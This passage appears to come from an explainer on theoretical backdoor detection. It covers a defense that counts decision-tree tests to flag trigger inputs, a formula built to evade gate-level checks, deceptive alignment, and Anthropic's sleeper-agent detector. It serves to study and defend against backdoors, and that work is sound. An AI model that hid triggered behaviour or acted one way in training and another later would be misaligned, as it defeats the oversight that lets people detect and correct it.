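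For some classes between these cases, such as decision trees, a defender can do better than relearning the function. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 endpoints, inputs are evenly distributed, and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰. A random input then needs 20 or more tests with probability below 0.1 percent. If the honest tree reaches its answer on the trigger after a tests and the backdoored tree after b, the trees must disagree on every input that has the same results on all these tests, which is at least a share 2^(−(a+b)) of inputs. That share can be at most ε, so a + b is at least 40. Since a is almost always below 20, b is almost always above 20. The defender only has to count the tests and reject any input that needs 20 or more.

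Christiano and colleagues call a defense mechanistic if, like this one, it exploits how the function computes its answer. An obvious way to extend this defense to other functions would be to flag inputs that cause rare patterns inside the computation, but checking only individual gates can miss a plant. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from an honest one on a single input, even though every gate in it receives every combination of values at least one-eighth of the time.

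The game's assumptions don't fit language models well. Its functions output only yes or no, while a language model writes text. A real attacker can also choose the trigger, such as a statement about the year. In the bank's case, a triggered application contains secret digits that make it unlike a random one.

Christiano and colleagues were interested in deceptive alignment, in which a model learns by itself to cooperate during training and misbehave later. In that case, no attacker is constrained by a random trigger, and relearning the model might reproduce the problem. They think mechanistic defenses are more promising and suggest giving the defender information about how the model was made. In their circuit construction, for example, a defender who had the original secret key could easily recognize the trigger.

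Anthropic's detector for its sleeper agents checks a language model's inputs mechanistically, using the model's activations. There is no theorem establishing when it would work on other models.
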